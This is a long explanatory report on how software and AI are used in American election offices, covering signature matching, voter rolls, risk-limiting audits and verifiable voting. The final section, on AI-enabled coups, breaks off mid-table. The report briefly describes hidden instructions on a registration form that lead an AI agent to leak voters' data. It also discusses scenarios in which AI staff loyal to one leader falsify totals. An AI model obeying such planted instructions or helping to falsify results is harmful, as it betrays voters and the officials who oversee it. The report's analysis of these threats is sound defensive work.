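The central tallies in Manila, Nairobi and Caracas ran on computers. American officials also count votes with software, but thousands of offices run it separately. Software handles part of almost every task in an election office, and a person can still override it in most of them.

| Task | What software does | Who can overrule it | What remains to check |
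|---|---|---|---|
| Checking in voters | Finds the voter in an electronic poll book and records the check-in | A poll worker, by offering a provisional ballot | The check-in log |
| Counting | Reads the marks on paper ballots | Officials, by counting by hand | Ballots and poll tapes |
| Unclear marks | Picks out doubtful ballots and displays them | A panel of election workers | Ballots and a log of the panel's decisions |
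| Signatures on mail ballots | In some counties, compares the envelope with signatures on file | Staff or a county board, usually only when the software finds no match | Envelopes and filed signatures |
| Voter rolls | Matches voters with other government records | State and local officials | Registration history and notices to voters |
| Audits | Draws the sample and does the arithmetic | Auditors, who read the ballots themselves | Ballots and the published sample |
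| Public information | Answers voters' questions | The office, but only for its own chatbot | Often nothing the office can see |

### Poll books, scanners and unclear marks

An electronic poll book is a tablet or laptop that replaces the printed list of voters. Connecting the devices lets poll workers see whether someone has already checked in elsewhere, so a county can let people vote at any location. Device failures usually cause long lines rather than a false count. In November 2016, laptops in Durham County, North Carolina, wrongly showed that some people had already voted, and the county went back to paper lists. A later federal examination found no evidence of hacking.

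Most ballot scanners apply simple rules, such as counting a mark if the voter has filled in enough of the oval. Programs that learn from examples can do better with odd marks. In *Artificial Intelligence for Electoral Management*, a report for the intergovernmental organization International IDEA, Juneja (2024) cites research in which such programs reached 99.984 percent accuracy, or 16 errors in 100,000 readings. Error rates in Wisconsin's recounts are far higher, but they also include clerical mistakes. Juneja still advises offices to use such programs alongside their existing counting methods, because officials may be unable to explain a rare error to the public. In Indonesia, a program called Sirekap, which read scanned results sheets, caused controversy after people reported irregularities in its figures.

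Federal testing covers the equipment that counts votes. In December 2025, five more voting systems were being tested against the newest federal standard, according to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Congress now requires penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into a system, and the commission (2026) says it has required them since late 2022. Signature-matching programs fall outside this testing because they do not record or count votes, although they can affect whether officials count a ballot.

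In Georgia, voters choose candidates on a touchscreen that prints a ballot with the chosen names and a QR code. The scanner reads the QR code, which voters can't read themselves. A 2024 law banned the use of such codes in counting from July 2026, but the state did not replace its machines in time. Governor Brian Kemp signed a law in June that postponed the ban and established automatic hand recounts, according to Ballotpedia's *Georgia enacts legislation extending voting machine deadline, establishing automatic hand recounts* (2026).

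Unclear marks go through adjudication. The software sets aside ballots such as those with two candidates marked in one race, and workers, often one from each party, look at the ballot image and decide what the voter meant. They see only the ballots the software sets aside. If a voter's mark is too faint for the scanner to register, the race may look blank, and whether anyone reviews it depends on the county's settings. An audit can find the missing vote because auditors read the paper ballots.

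### Signature matching

At least 29 of the largest American counties use software to check signatures on mail ballots, according to Juneja, who also cites a 2015 study that found accuracy as low as 74.3 percent for signature-matching tools. Newer software may well do better, but forged signatures are rare, so even a good program will mostly flag honest voters. If a county received 100,000 envelopes, ten of them with forged signatures, software with 74.3 percent accuracy on both genuine and forged signatures would flag about seven forgeries and 25,700 genuine signatures. At 99 percent accuracy, it would flag about ten forgeries and 1,000 genuine signatures.

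Pima County, Arizona, uses AI to find envelopes with no signature, according to Truthout's *Poll Finds Election Officials Fear for Their Safety, Political Interference*. This task is much easier, and a worker can confirm the result at a glance.

### The North Carolina pilot

A 2023 state law required North Carolina to try signature-matching software on mail ballots from the 2024 primary. The North Carolina State Board of Elections chose ten counties at random after ranking counties by population, racial diversity and region, according to its *State Board Finalizes Presidential Primary Candidates* (2024). The pilot could not affect whether any ballot counted.

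Karen Brinson Bell (2024), the state board's director, set out a two-stage review in *Numbered Memo 2024-04*. The software first compared the signature on the envelope with the one on file, using the same sensitivity setting in every county. If it found a match, nobody looked further. If it did not, the county board compared the signatures in an open meeting, voted and recorded its decision in a spreadsheet. Members had to presume that the signature was genuine. They could reject it only if it differed from every signature on file in "multiple, significant, and obvious respects," beyond a reasonable doubt and without a reasonable explanation, such as illness or age.

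The pilot started late. WUNC (2024) reported that in April 2024, a month after the primary, the state was still looking for a vendor and had less than three weeks left before its report to the legislature was due. The scanners arrived in June.

Carolina Public Press later reported the results:

| | All ten counties | Rowan County |
|---|---|---|
| Ballots checked | 2,235 | 308 |
| Signatures the software did not match | 239 | 24 |
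| Signatures that people also rejected | 6 | 1 |

The software failed to match about 11 percent of signatures, and people then accepted more than 97 percent of those signatures. Officials nationwide rejected about 1.2 percent of returned mail ballots in 2024, for all reasons combined.

In Rowan County, voters whose ballots needed a second look were 67 years old on average. Sharon Main, the county's elections director, said their handwriting still resembled the signatures on file but was shakier. Many of the filed signatures came from electronic pads at driver's license offices, and the software had trouble comparing them with ink signatures. It also rejected valid signatures when voters wrote outside the box, and the scanners had difficulty reading barcodes on envelopes.

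These problems might shrink with better equipment and a larger signature box. Bertie County had to review only one ballot, and Pamlico County reported no issues. But the pilot could not have shown whether the software catches forgeries. Nobody reviewed the 1,996 signatures that it matched, so a skillful forgery among them would have passed unnoticed. The state could have tested this by mixing in forged signatures. The six rejected signatures do not show whether it catches forgeries either, because the pilot had no procedure for asking those voters whether they had signed.

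About 5 percent of North Carolina's voters cast mail ballots in most presidential elections, or roughly 275,000 people in 2024. If the software had been used statewide that year, at the pilot's rates it would have flagged about 29,000 of those ballots, and county boards would have rejected about 740. The pilot had only six rejections, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 300 to 1,600. Allison Riggs won her seat on the state supreme court that year by 734 votes. The rejected ballots would not all have belonged to one candidate's supporters, but a losing candidate would have had good reason to fight over them.

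The pilot cost more than $450,000, or about $200 per ballot, though most of the money went to equipment the state could in principle reuse. Durham County spent 80 staff hours on it. Jay DeLancy, who runs the Voter Integrity Project and had recommended signature matching to legislators in 2018, changed his mind after reading the results, saying "it's just not going to work." North Carolina already requires witnesses and a copy of a photo ID with each mail ballot, so the software would probably add little protection.

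### Voter rolls and mass challenges

Election officials use software to find voters who have died or moved away, whom they must remove from the rolls. The Electronic Registration Information Center (ERIC), a consortium of states, compares voter rolls with motor vehicle and other official records. Its machine-learning software flags possible duplicate registrations and people who may be eligible but unregistered. State officials decide what to do with the results. Nine Republican-led states left ERIC in 2022 and 2023.

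Simple matching can produce serious errors because many people share a name and a birth date. If two states each have 1,000 voters called John Smith, with birth dates spread evenly over 50 years, chance alone will produce about 55 matching pairs. Juneja cites a study which found that Crosscheck, an older program that compared rolls between states, risked removing at least 300 eligible voters for each double vote it prevented.

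In May 2026 the North Carolina State Board of Elections (2026) announced preliminary results from comparing its voter rolls with federal records. About 34,000 registered voters appeared to have died, and the federal immigration agency was still processing other records. County staff can check a supposed death against a death certificate. An old immigration record is a less reliable basis for removing someone, because the person may since have become a citizen. Federal law bars states from systematic removals in the last 90 days before a federal election and requires them to send a notice before removing someone who seems to have moved.

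Activists can use similar software to challenge other people's registrations. Georgia's 2021 election law confirmed that one voter may challenge any number of others in the same county. ProPublica counted close to 100,000 challenges filed in the state over the next two years and found that six people had filed almost all of them. Counties upheld about 11,000.

Rick Richards, a retired doctor in Georgia, promoted EagleAI, a program that combines voter files with other public records so that volunteers can quickly find suspicious registrations and prepare challenges. The election board of Columbia County, Georgia, agreed in December 2023 to use it. Supporters argue that volunteers can find outdated registrations that busy offices miss, and some of the entries they find are certainly outdated. The Brennan Center considers such tools unreliable and fears that activists will use them to file frivolous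 challenges. Its report *States Take the Lead in Regulating AI in Elections* (2024) recommended that states regulate AI in voter challenges but found no bill that year to do so.

Software makes voter challenges quicker to file but does little to shorten the hearings. A board that spent five minutes on each of 10,000 challenges would need more than 800 hours. Members who are short of time may reject valid challenges or, worse, remove eligible voters without looking at the evidence.

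### Audits and answers to voters

In risk-limiting audits, software typically picks the ballots at random, using a starting number that officials generate in public, and calculates whether the sample is large enough. Some audits need less software. A 2026 Alabama law requires each county to audit all the ballots in one precinct for one race after every general election, according to Ballotpedia's *Alabama enacts post-election audit law, 13 other election-related bills in 2026 session* (2026).

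Researchers have also trained programs to look for signs of fraud in published results. Juneja warns that these programs are generally accurate only when there is a lot of fraud, so they would be least useful in a close race. Unusual results in a precinct could still be a reason to check the ballots.

Election offices have the least control over the answers voters get from commercial chatbots. In 2024 the Grok chatbot on the social network X gave false information about ballot deadlines. Election officials from five states complained, and X changed Grok to direct users with such questions to the federal site Vote.gov. The States United Democracy Center (2026) examined nearly 1,000 AI-generated answers from the fall of 2025 and the winter of 2026. It found improvements, but the chatbots still sent voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

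### How many offices use AI

The usual figures of 8 and 16 percent come from surveys the Brennan Center conducted in successive years. *Local Election Officials Survey 2025* (2025) gives the 8 percent figure, and *Local Election Officials Survey 2026* (2026) gives the 16 percent figure, which people were still quoting in May 2026.

| Survey | Respondents | Use AI in their work | Want government guidance on AI | Approached by AI vendors |
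|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 735 | 5% | 31% | 11% |
| April–May 2025 | 858 | 8% | 40% | 15% |
| January–February 2026 | 834 | 16% | 46% | 19% |

The Brennan Center first published a figure of 7 percent for 2024, then lowered it to 5 after correcting a weighting error. Each survey has a margin of error of 3 points, so the rise from 5 to 8 percent could be chance, but the rise to 16 almost certainly is not. Only about one in ten of the officials it invited in 2025 and 2026 responded. The center weighted the answers by region and jurisdiction size, but this cannot correct for officials who answered because they were especially interested in the subject.

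Election offices use AI mostly for routine work. The Brennan Center's *Survey Finds Election Officials Remain Concerned About Safety, Lack of Government Support* (2026) lists drafting social media posts and press releases and creating graphics as the most common uses. The survey probably misses employees who use a chatbot without telling their boss.

The number also depends on what people call AI. Juneja's definition is broad enough to cover ordinary statistical models and signature matching, but an official who has used signature-matching software for years may not think of it as AI. *Why Electoral Authorities Need an AI Framework* (Fernández Gibaja, 2025) reports that nearly one in three electoral authorities use AI in some form, based on International IDEA's discussions in more than 70 countries. That figure is not directly comparable with the American one, since many of those authorities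 run elections for a whole country.

### What the rules allow

In March 2026 the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *AI in Action* (2026) described how American offices were using AI:

- drafting a year of social media posts;
- assigning poll workers to shifts;
- forecasting turnout from past elections;
- transcribing meetings and summarizing them;
- turning manuals into training materials for particular jobs.

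The Commission's voluntary guidance advises offices not to begin their use of AI with legal determinations or "mission-critical processes." It tells them never to enter voters' registration records, internal security plans or unpublished information into AI tools, and to have a person review everything the tools produce. One office's transcript contained inappropriate words that nobody had spoken, an error that such a review could catch.

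Poll worker schedules have to account for party balance. If a program assigned two members of the same party to a job that requires members of different parties, the second signature would lose most of its value. A clerk can easily check the schedule for this and should do so before sending it out.

The ban on entering registration records conflicts with what some vendors sell. CivAI's *Essential AI Literacy for Elections Professionals in 2026* (2026), a guide from a group that demonstrates AI risks, describes products that read registration forms and compare records to check eligibility. Most use older forms of machine learning, but some include AI agents that make decisions as they process paperwork. Someone could submit a form with hidden instructions that an employee would ignore but that lead an agent to leak voters' data.

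Ohio has built a more cautious tool called EVA, which it presented at the National Association of Secretaries of State's *EVA* (2026) session. EVA answers officials' questions using only official election materials. It has no open internet access, makes no decisions and requires a person to verify its answers. A tool like this might have helped Washoe County's commissioners in 2024, when a lawyer wrongly told them they could vote their conscience. But if such a tool gave the same wrong answer, officials in many counties could act on it at once.

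States have passed many laws on AI in campaigns but very few on AI in election offices. Maryland became the 30th state with a law on election deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings), according to Biometric Update's *Election deepfake laws spread across US ahead of 2026 midterms* (2026). The Brennan Center's 2024 review found no state bill offering guidance on using AI in election administration. A Senate bill would have the Election Assistance Commission write voluntary guidelines, according to LegiPlex's *Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act*.

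Two states considered outright bans. A 2023 Arizona bill would have kept AI and "learning software" out of voting machines, signature checks and electronic adjudication, according to a summary by the Arizona House of Representatives. Katie Hobbs, by then the governor, vetoed it. A Nevada bill to ban AI in equipment for voting and for processing or counting ballots failed in April 2025, according to LegiScan's *NV AB271* (2025). A ban would be hard to define, and under a definition as broad as Juneja's, it could outlaw scanners that have worked well for decades.

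### Who supplies the equipment

Election Systems & Software, Dominion Voting Systems and Hart InterCivic have together long supplied the voting equipment for about nine in ten American voters. In October 2025 Scott Leiendecker, a former Republican election director in St. Louis, bought Dominion and renamed it Liberty Vote. At the time, counties in more than half the states used the company's equipment, and Georgia used it statewide.

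A new owner does not change the software on machines that counties already have, and counties test the machines before each election. But the company supplies updates and repairs, so its customers depend on the new owner. Trump's supporters spread false claims about Dominion after 2020, and some Democrats worried about Leiendecker's Republican background after the sale, but neither the claims nor the worries are evidence that anyone altered a vote.

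Leiendecker also founded KNOWiNK, a leading maker of electronic poll books. In counties that buy from both companies, the poll book and the scanner now come from suppliers with close ties. Comparing check-ins with ballots after the polls close is more reassuring when unrelated companies made the two devices. Poll workers can depend less on the suppliers by keeping their own count of voters.

Scanners also need a new file for every election to link each position on the ballot to a candidate, and races differ from one town to the next. Large counties often prepare the file themselves, while many small ones pay the manufacturer or a regional contractor. One contractor's mistake can therefore affect several counties.

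In Antrim County, Michigan, officials changed some ballots in October 2020, after a contractor had prepared the election files, but did not update all the scanners. As a result, election-night totals showed Biden ahead in the heavily Republican county. The printed poll tapes had the correct presidential totals, and the clerk's office fixed the error within days. A hand count of the presidential ballots in December changed Trump's margin by only 12 votes.

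### Certification

No American jurisdiction is known to let an AI system certify an election result. The Election Reformers Network's survey of local certification covers all 50 states, and in each one a board or an official certifies the results. *A Democracy Cannot Run on an AI Model*, a cautionary opinion article in The Fulcrum, acknowledges that AI is not yet counting votes. Ordinary software adds up the totals that officials sign, and a board member can still check the addition with the poll tapes and a calculator.

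## Paper ballots, audits and verifiable voting: checks that rest on evidence

Poll tapes and a calculator cannot show whether the scanners read the ballots correctly. To test that, someone has to look at the paper.

### Software independence

Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*, named software independence as the property that makes such a test possible. A voting system is software-independent if an unnoticed software fault cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome. The software may still have faults, but any fault that changes the winner must leave evidence outside the software.

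Rivest and Wack chose this standard because nobody can prove that a large program has no errors. Testing helps but does not catch every error. They describe a voting machine that held 3,000 votes when officials expected it to hold 10,000. The county lost 4,400 votes and had to rerun part of the election. Rivest and Wack doubt that an Election Day test would have exposed the fault.

A paperless touchscreen fails the standard because its software writes the only record of the votes. A scanner that reads hand-marked ballots meets it because the voter marks the paper before any software is involved. If the law also treats the paper as the official ballot, officials can use it to correct a wrong result without holding a new election. Rivest and Wack call this property strong software independence.

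Ballots printed by touchscreens are weaker evidence because software chooses what to print and the voter has to catch any mistake. The Carter Center's *The Georgia Risk-Limiting Audit/Hand Tally* (2020) cites a University of Michigan experiment in which 40 percent of voters checked their printed ballots and only 6 percent caught errors the researchers had introduced. At that rate, a machine that altered 1,000 ballots would still prompt about 60 complaints, which poll workers might notice if someone compared reports from different polling places. Paper protects blind voters less because they may need software to read the printed ballot back to them.

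Paper ballots are useful as a check only if people can and do examine them. Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Declaration of Software Independence* that a method of detecting errors must be legal and practical, without raising too many false alarms. If the law forbids opening the ballot boxes after an election, the ballots inside cannot reveal a faulty scanner.

### How a risk-limiting audit works

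A risk-limiting audit checks a sample of the paper ballots and goes to a full hand count if the sample leaves too much doubt. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will let a wrong winner stand. The lecture notes *Auditing Elections* explain that with a limit of 5 percent, if a full hand count would show a different winner, the audit has at least a 95 percent chance of leading to that count. This does not mean that a certified result has a 5 percent chance of being wrong. If the reported winner is right, the worst outcome is an unnecessary hand count.

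The simplest version, a ballot-polling audit, resembles an opinion poll of the paper ballots:

1. Each county writes a manifest, a list of its ballot containers, the batches in each container and the number of ballots in each batch. Staff should check the total against the number of voters in the poll books.
2. Officials roll ten-sided dice in public, usually 20 times, to produce a 20-digit number called the seed.
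3. A published program turns the seed into a list of ballots, such as the 43rd ballot in batch 4 of container 3. Anyone who enters the same seed and manifest gets the same list.
4. Workers find those ballots and read the votes by eye. They stop if the sample supports the reported winner strongly enough, and otherwise draw more.

A common method called BRAVO uses a simple stopping rule for the last step. Auditors keep a running score that starts at 1. If the reported winner has 55 percent of the vote and the loser 45, each sampled ballot for the winner multiplies the score by 1.1 (55 divided by 50), and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.9. The audit stops when the score reaches 1 divided by the risk limit, according to *RAIRE* (2019). At a 5 percent limit, that score is 20.

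If the race was really a tie, each ballot is equally likely to raise or lower the score by 10 percent, as in a fair bet. A gambler who starts a fair game with one dollar has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 dollars, so the audit accepts a wrong result at most 5 percent of the time.

If the reported result is correct, the score tends to grow. When the margin is m, written as a fraction, each ballot adds on average about m²/2 to the score's natural logarithm, which has to reach ln(1/a), where a is the risk limit. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives the expected sample:

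n ≈ 2 ln(1/a) / m²

At a 5 percent risk limit, the numerator is about 6. Halving the margin quadruples the number of ballots to check. Turnout hardly affects that number as long as the sample is a small share of the ballots cast.

A comparison audit needs a much smaller sample. Auditors check each sampled ballot against the scanner's own record of it. One misread ballot can change the margin by at most two votes, so if the reported winner is wrong, the scanners must have misread at least a fraction m/2 of the ballots. The chance that n random ballots all match is at most (1 − m/2)ⁿ. Setting this equal to a gives a sample of roughly 2 ln(1/a)/m ballots, the same formula without the square.

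| Margin | Expected sample, ballot polling | Sample for a comparison audit that finds no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 60 |
| 5% | 2,400 | 120 |
| 2% | 15,000 | 300 |
| 0.24% | 1,040,000 | 2,500 |

The ballot-polling figures are average sample sizes, and a sample of that size is enough to finish the audit only slightly more than half the time. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) suggests drawing two to four times as many ballots for about a 90 percent chance of finishing in one round.

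Comparison audits need scanners that can link each electronic record to a particular sheet of paper. Georgia's could not do so in 2020.

### Georgia's hand tally in 2020

Georgia's State Election Board adopted its first statewide audit rule in September 2020, with a risk limit of 10 percent. The rule let Secretary of State Brad Raffensperger choose which race to audit. VotingWorks, a nonprofit that supplied the audit software, estimated from polls that auditing one of the state's two U.S. Senate races would require a sample of only about 1,900 ballots.

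Raffensperger chose the presidential race, in which Biden led by 0.3 percent. For that margin and risk limit, the formula gives an average sample of about 500,000 ballots, but the planned sample was 1.5 million. Finding 1.5 million particular ballots in thousands of boxes would have taken longer than counting every ballot, so on November 11 he announced a full hand tally, which amounts to an audit with a risk limit of zero.

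Counties had less than 48 hours to prepare and five and a half days to finish. Workers sat in pairs. One was supposed to pick up a ballot and read out the candidate's name, and the other was supposed to confirm it and put the ballot on the right pile. Fulton County had up to 174 pairs at work. Panels with one Republican and one Democrat ruled on unclear ballots.

The workers counted 2,475,141 votes for Biden and 2,462,857 for Trump, a lead of 12,284. According to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2020), the hand tally differed from the machine count by 0.1053 percent in total votes (about 5,300 votes) and 0.0099 percent in the margin (about 500 votes). Most of the small errors canceled out, leaving a difference much smaller than Biden's lead. The audit confirmed the winner, but the official margin came from the corrected machine count and the later recount.

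The tally also found that four counties had left votes out of their first totals. In Floyd County, 2,600 ballots had gone uncounted after a scanner jammed at an early-voting site. The ballots were in storage, so officials could add them to the count before the state certified the results. Comparing the number of ballots with the number of voter check-ins should have caught an omission that large earlier.

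The Carter Center sent 52 monitors to 25 counties, which held about 60 percent of the votes. They saw lapses in custody, including an open box of ballots that workers left under a table during lunch. In one county, three counts of a batch came up 20 ballots short before officials found the missing ballots stuck inside the scanner's box. In another, an official told the counters to accept a shortfall of the same size and move on. The monitors judged that ballot security held up overall and saw no sign that differences in counting methods had affected accuracy.

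Changing the winner through the hand tally would have required moving more than 6,000 ballots from Biden's pile to Trump's. If no table moved more than 50, the scheme would have needed over 120 tables, with two people at each and party monitors walking around the room. In nine counties the Carter Center recorded interference or hostility from Republican monitors, which reduced one worker to tears. In three counties the parties supplied some of the counters, and the Center heard of only one incident there. People may be less suspicious of a count when they take part in it.

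The Georgia Secretary of State later published the tally sheets from all 41,881 batches, so anyone could check the addition.

### Where audits are required

More than a dozen states require or are testing risk-limiting audits, according to The Durango Herald. Many others hand-count a fixed amount. In Iowa, officials check one randomly chosen precinct in each of the 99 counties (Billings, 2026, *Auditor Jill Ozuna conducts post-election audit in Montgomery County*). If a county has 20 precincts and one has a faulty scanner, this check will miss it 95 percent of the time. It is better at catching a widespread fault. If a quarter of the precincts in each of ten counties were affected, all ten checks would miss the fault only about 6 percent of the time.

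Wyoming's legislature required a hand count of 5 percent of ballots in certain races in 2026, after complaints about machines. All 23 counties confirmed the machine results, according to Wyoming Public Radio's *23 counties confirm machine tabulator accuracy after hand count audit* (2026). Campbell County found ten discrepancies and traced every one to the people counting by hand. Albany County put the cost at roughly $500.

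Kansas gives special attention to close races. In November 2026, three statewide contests ended with margins of 11,100, 6,900 and 5,600 votes, and audits shifted fewer than 100 votes across all three, according to KSAL's *November Election Certified Following Audits*. The state's elections director attributed the changes to voters who had circled a name or only partly filled in an oval.

Georgia also audits images of its ballots. In 2026 the company Enhanced Voting found 204 discrepancies in 4.2 million ballots, according to CBS News' *Secretary of State finds few discrepancies in Georgia midterm election ballot audit* (2026). This is an inexpensive way to find ordinary misreadings in every race, but the images come from the voting system the audit is supposed to test. For a similar reason, Rivest and Wack opposed letting one vendor's electronic system verify another's. An image audit is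 therefore a poor replacement for a hand check of the paper, though it is a useful addition.

### Colorado in November 2026

Colorado passed the first law requiring risk-limiting audits in 2009 and held its first statewide audit in 2017. Its counties do comparison audits, except one, which counts all its ballots by hand. The secretary of state chooses at least one statewide contest to audit, along with contests in each county. For the 2025 election the state set a risk limit of 3 percent, according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Risk-limit Set for the 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025).

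In each Colorado county, a Democrat and a Republican examine the ballots together. Local party chairs nominate them and the clerk appoints them, as Gigafact's *Are Colorado election audits run solely by Democrats?* (2026) explains. They enter the votes they see into the state's software, which compares them with the scanner's records. Discrepancies that could affect the winner lead to another round of auditing, and the state can order a full recount. The state has never needed to order one, according to The Durango Herald.

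In 2026 Colorado voters had until November 12 to fix problems with their mail ballots. Douglas County finished its audit the next day. On November 19 Secretary of State Jena Griswold announced that the statewide audit had found no discrepancies, according to Focal News' *Colorado's Post-Election Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results, Secretary of State Says* (2026). She probably meant none that could have changed a result, since people and scanners usually disagree about a few marks. Counties certified their results after the audit, so an error could still have been corrected in time.

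The Republican canvassers who refused to certify in six counties mostly criticized what the audits and the canvass leave out, and some of their criticisms are right.

Boulder County's Republicans objected that the audit covered only races with wide margins. An audit limits the risk only for the contests it targets, and lopsided contests need very small samples. The winner of the governor's race got 61 percent, so a comparison audit would need only a few dozen ballots. That sample would provide almost no evidence about a race decided by half a point.

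Auditing closer races would take little work. KVNF (2026) reported on November 6 that the Republican congresswoman Lauren Boebert was about 3,000 votes behind, a gap too wide for an automatic recount. Colorado's eight congressional districts averaged about 342,000 ballots, so her deficit was a little under 1 percent. At a 3 percent risk limit, a comparison audit of a race that close needs about 800 ballots if they all match. The state could audit every congressional race on this scale, which would be a good answer to the Boulder complaint.

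David Brown, the Boulder canvasser, also objected that the audit does not check signatures or eligibility, and worries that people could use ballots mailed to the wrong address. He is right about the audit, so the signature check has to catch stolen ballots before staff open the envelopes. Montrose County had 198 ballots with missing or mismatched signatures or missing identification in early November. If a voter does not resolve a mismatch, or denies having sent the ballot, the clerk passes the signatures to the district attorney. Reconciliation also limits how many ballots someone could add without matching voter records.

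A skilled forger could still get past a signature check. Colorado could use the audit's method and have bipartisan teams recheck a random sample of the envelopes that staff accepted. The teams could not retrieve any bad ballots, but they could estimate how many got through, and a large number would be grounds for an investigation like the one in North Carolina's 9th district.

Custody is the most serious of Brown's concerns. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) points out that a paper system cannot produce convincing evidence if nobody ensures that the paper is complete and intact. Statisticians therefore recommend a compliance audit, in which officials check the seals, custody logs and manifest before they trust the sample.

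Colorado keeps records of this kind. On October 31 a door at Montrose County's voting center failed to latch, and a man walked into the vestibule after hours, set off the alarm and put his ballot in the drop box. The clerk had surveillance footage and filed a report with the state, according to KVNF (2026). Canvass boards would have a stronger basis for confidence if every county had to publish a compliance review before the audit began.

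Brown's complaints about software and network monitoring are much weaker. Hausmann reported his claim that the system could have developed vulnerabilities since the state approved it. That may well be true, and it is the reason for auditing the paper ballots. If the ballots are intact and the sample is drawn honestly, auditors can check the result without knowing whether someone broke into the software. Security still matters because an attack could delay the count or damage voter records, and an attack on the tally could force the state to count millions of ballots by hand.

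### End-to-end verifiable voting

An audit still requires voters to trust that officials kept their ballots safe. End-to-end verifiable voting lets them check more of the process themselves, using cryptography. Designs differ, but a typical one works as follows:

1. The voter makes her choices, and the machine encrypts them and prints a tracking code. The code identifies the encrypted ballot but does not reveal the votes.
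2. She can either cast the ballot or challenge it. If she challenges it, the machine has to reveal what it encrypted, so she can see whether it matches her choices. That ballot no longer counts, and she votes again.
3. After the election, the office publishes every encrypted ballot. She looks for her tracking code to confirm that her ballot is in the count.
4. The encryption allows officials to add up the ballots without opening them. Several trustees, each holding part of a key, unlock only the total, and publish a mathematical proof that it is correct.
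5. Anyone can check the proof, using software from a source they trust.

The challenge works because the machine has to encrypt the ballot before the voter indicates whether to cast or challenge it. If one voter in 50 challenges at random, a machine that alters 100 ballots has about a 13 percent chance of escaping detection, and one that alters 500 has about a 1 in 24,000 chance. If nobody challenges, this check cannot detect any altered ballots.

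Microsoft developed free software of this type, called ElectionGuard. The town of Fulton, Wisconsin, tried it in a February 2020 primary, where a few hundred voters received tracking codes. The town took little risk because the official result came from paper ballots. The trial showed that voters could use the system, but for the same reason it did not show how the public would react if the two counts disagreed.

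If a voter claims that the machine showed her the wrong choices, officials may be unable to tell whether it did, or whether she made a mistake or is lying. A losing campaign could encourage false complaints. The proof also cannot show that each encrypted ballot came from an eligible voter, so poll workers still have to compare the number of ballots with the number of check-ins.

The check that trustees provide depends on their cooperation. Suppose there are five trustees and any three can unlock the total. Three who colluded could read individual votes, although they could not publish a false total with a valid proof. If three lost their keys, nobody could unlock the total, which is a good reason to keep paper ballots as well.

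Most voters will never understand the mathematics. Rivest and Wack thought this might not matter much, since people bank and shop online without understanding encryption. But a bank customer can usually notice missing money and complain, while a voter who distrusts an election has to rely on experts. A hand count is easier for a suspicious person to follow.

### What still depends on people

All of these methods require workers to store the ballots and write an accurate manifest, preferably from the poll books and a physical count of the ballots. If workers copied the manifest from the scanner's totals and the scanner had missed 2,600 ballots, the audit would miss them too.

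Officials also have to draw the sample honestly. Each die supplies one digit of the seed, so a person who cheated on a single roll could choose among only ten possible seeds. A conspirator who knew the seed early could tamper with ballots the audit would not check, so counties should finish their manifests and secure their ballots before anyone rolls the dice. Colorado published its 2025 seed, 54023377576816319259, so anyone with the manifests and the state's open-source program could repeat the draw. The two people who read the ballots must still report them accurately.

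Finally, someone has to act if the audit does not support the reported winner. The Carter Center found that laws on traditional audits rarely say what happens if the sample disagrees with the original result. A risk-limiting audit is supposed to continue to a full hand count in that case, and the result should replace the reported one. An official who stops sampling early because of a deadline removes the audit's guarantee. State law can prevent this by requiring the audit before certification, as Colorado does, and by making the full hand count binding. Even then, a court may have to enforce the law, and the courts may be unwilling, as they were in Venezuela in 2024.

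## Who could stop a stolen result if election administration were automated

An official who wants to falsify a count today needs the cooperation of some of the people who run the scanners, reconcile the ballots and enter the totals. Some researchers expect AI to remove this need for cooperation throughout government. They write mostly about armies and bureaucracies, so applying their argument to vote counts takes some inference.

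### Fewer helpers, fewer refusals

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) begins with the observation that even dictators depend on soldiers to follow orders and civil servants to carry out policies. Some of these people refuse or tell the press. A leader whose soldiers and civil servants were AI systems loyal only to him would not have to persuade anyone.

The three researchers briefly mention election offices, writing that loyal AI staff would be "especially concerning" in institutions meant to check executive power, "like electoral commissions." Their scenarios mostly involve military robots, hacking or political strategy. In one, a head of state wins landslides through AI-designed campaigns, which would not require a false count. It is a short inference that loyal AI staff at an election office could also produce a false total.

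They have in mind AI that outperforms the best human experts, which did not exist when they wrote. Ordinary software already adds up precinct totals, so election offices could lose their human checks long before anyone could automate an army.

A refusal protects the public only if the person who refuses is hard to replace. Davidson and colleagues cite the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, when the attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than fire the prosecutor investigating President Nixon, and the next official in line fired the prosecutor instead. A president would find it much harder to replace thousands of county workers during a canvass. If an AI system refused, an official might only need to switch to a different one.

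Hadshar described a different danger in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. She does not expect Americans to lose the vote, but in her scenario party insiders choose the candidates with biased AI systems run by large technology companies, and a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment. Even if officials counted every ballot honestly, the election would still decide little. Her point about cooperation does apply to vote counting. Launching a coup or running a huge company now takes many willing people, which "puts a limit on how crazy your project can be," and she expects that limit to disappear.

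The limit could disappear without anyone planning a theft, because an honest office that struggles to find poll workers could automate to get the work done. The forum post *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution* argues that a government that needs fewer people for policing and war "has fewer people whose refusal can constrain it." The post does not discuss vote counting, but its question of how many people must cooperate applies there too. It also concedes that an automated army would still need maintenance and supplies. An automated election office would likewise need people to hand out ballots and move boxes, and some of them would see things they could report.

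### Four ways to divide the work

The next table compares four arrangements, all of which keep paper ballots and polling-place scanners.

| Arrangement | Who could alter totals | Who would notice | Who could refuse | Who could compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Today's offices** | Poll workers, county staff or an equipment supplier | Colleagues, party observers, canvassers and auditors | Many people in every county | Courts and state officials, by ordering a named person to act |
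| **Local AI assistants:** each office chooses its own tools and can switch them off | The same people, and the assistant's supplier | The same people, if they still compare the records themselves | The same people, though offices may employ fewer of them | The same courts and officials |
| **Shared system:** one state system checks signatures, rules on unclear marks and reconciles ballots, and local boards sign | Whoever controls its software or settings | Auditors, and boards that compare its totals with their own poll tapes | A few operators, while boards could only withhold their signatures | Courts could order boards to sign and the state office to correct the system |
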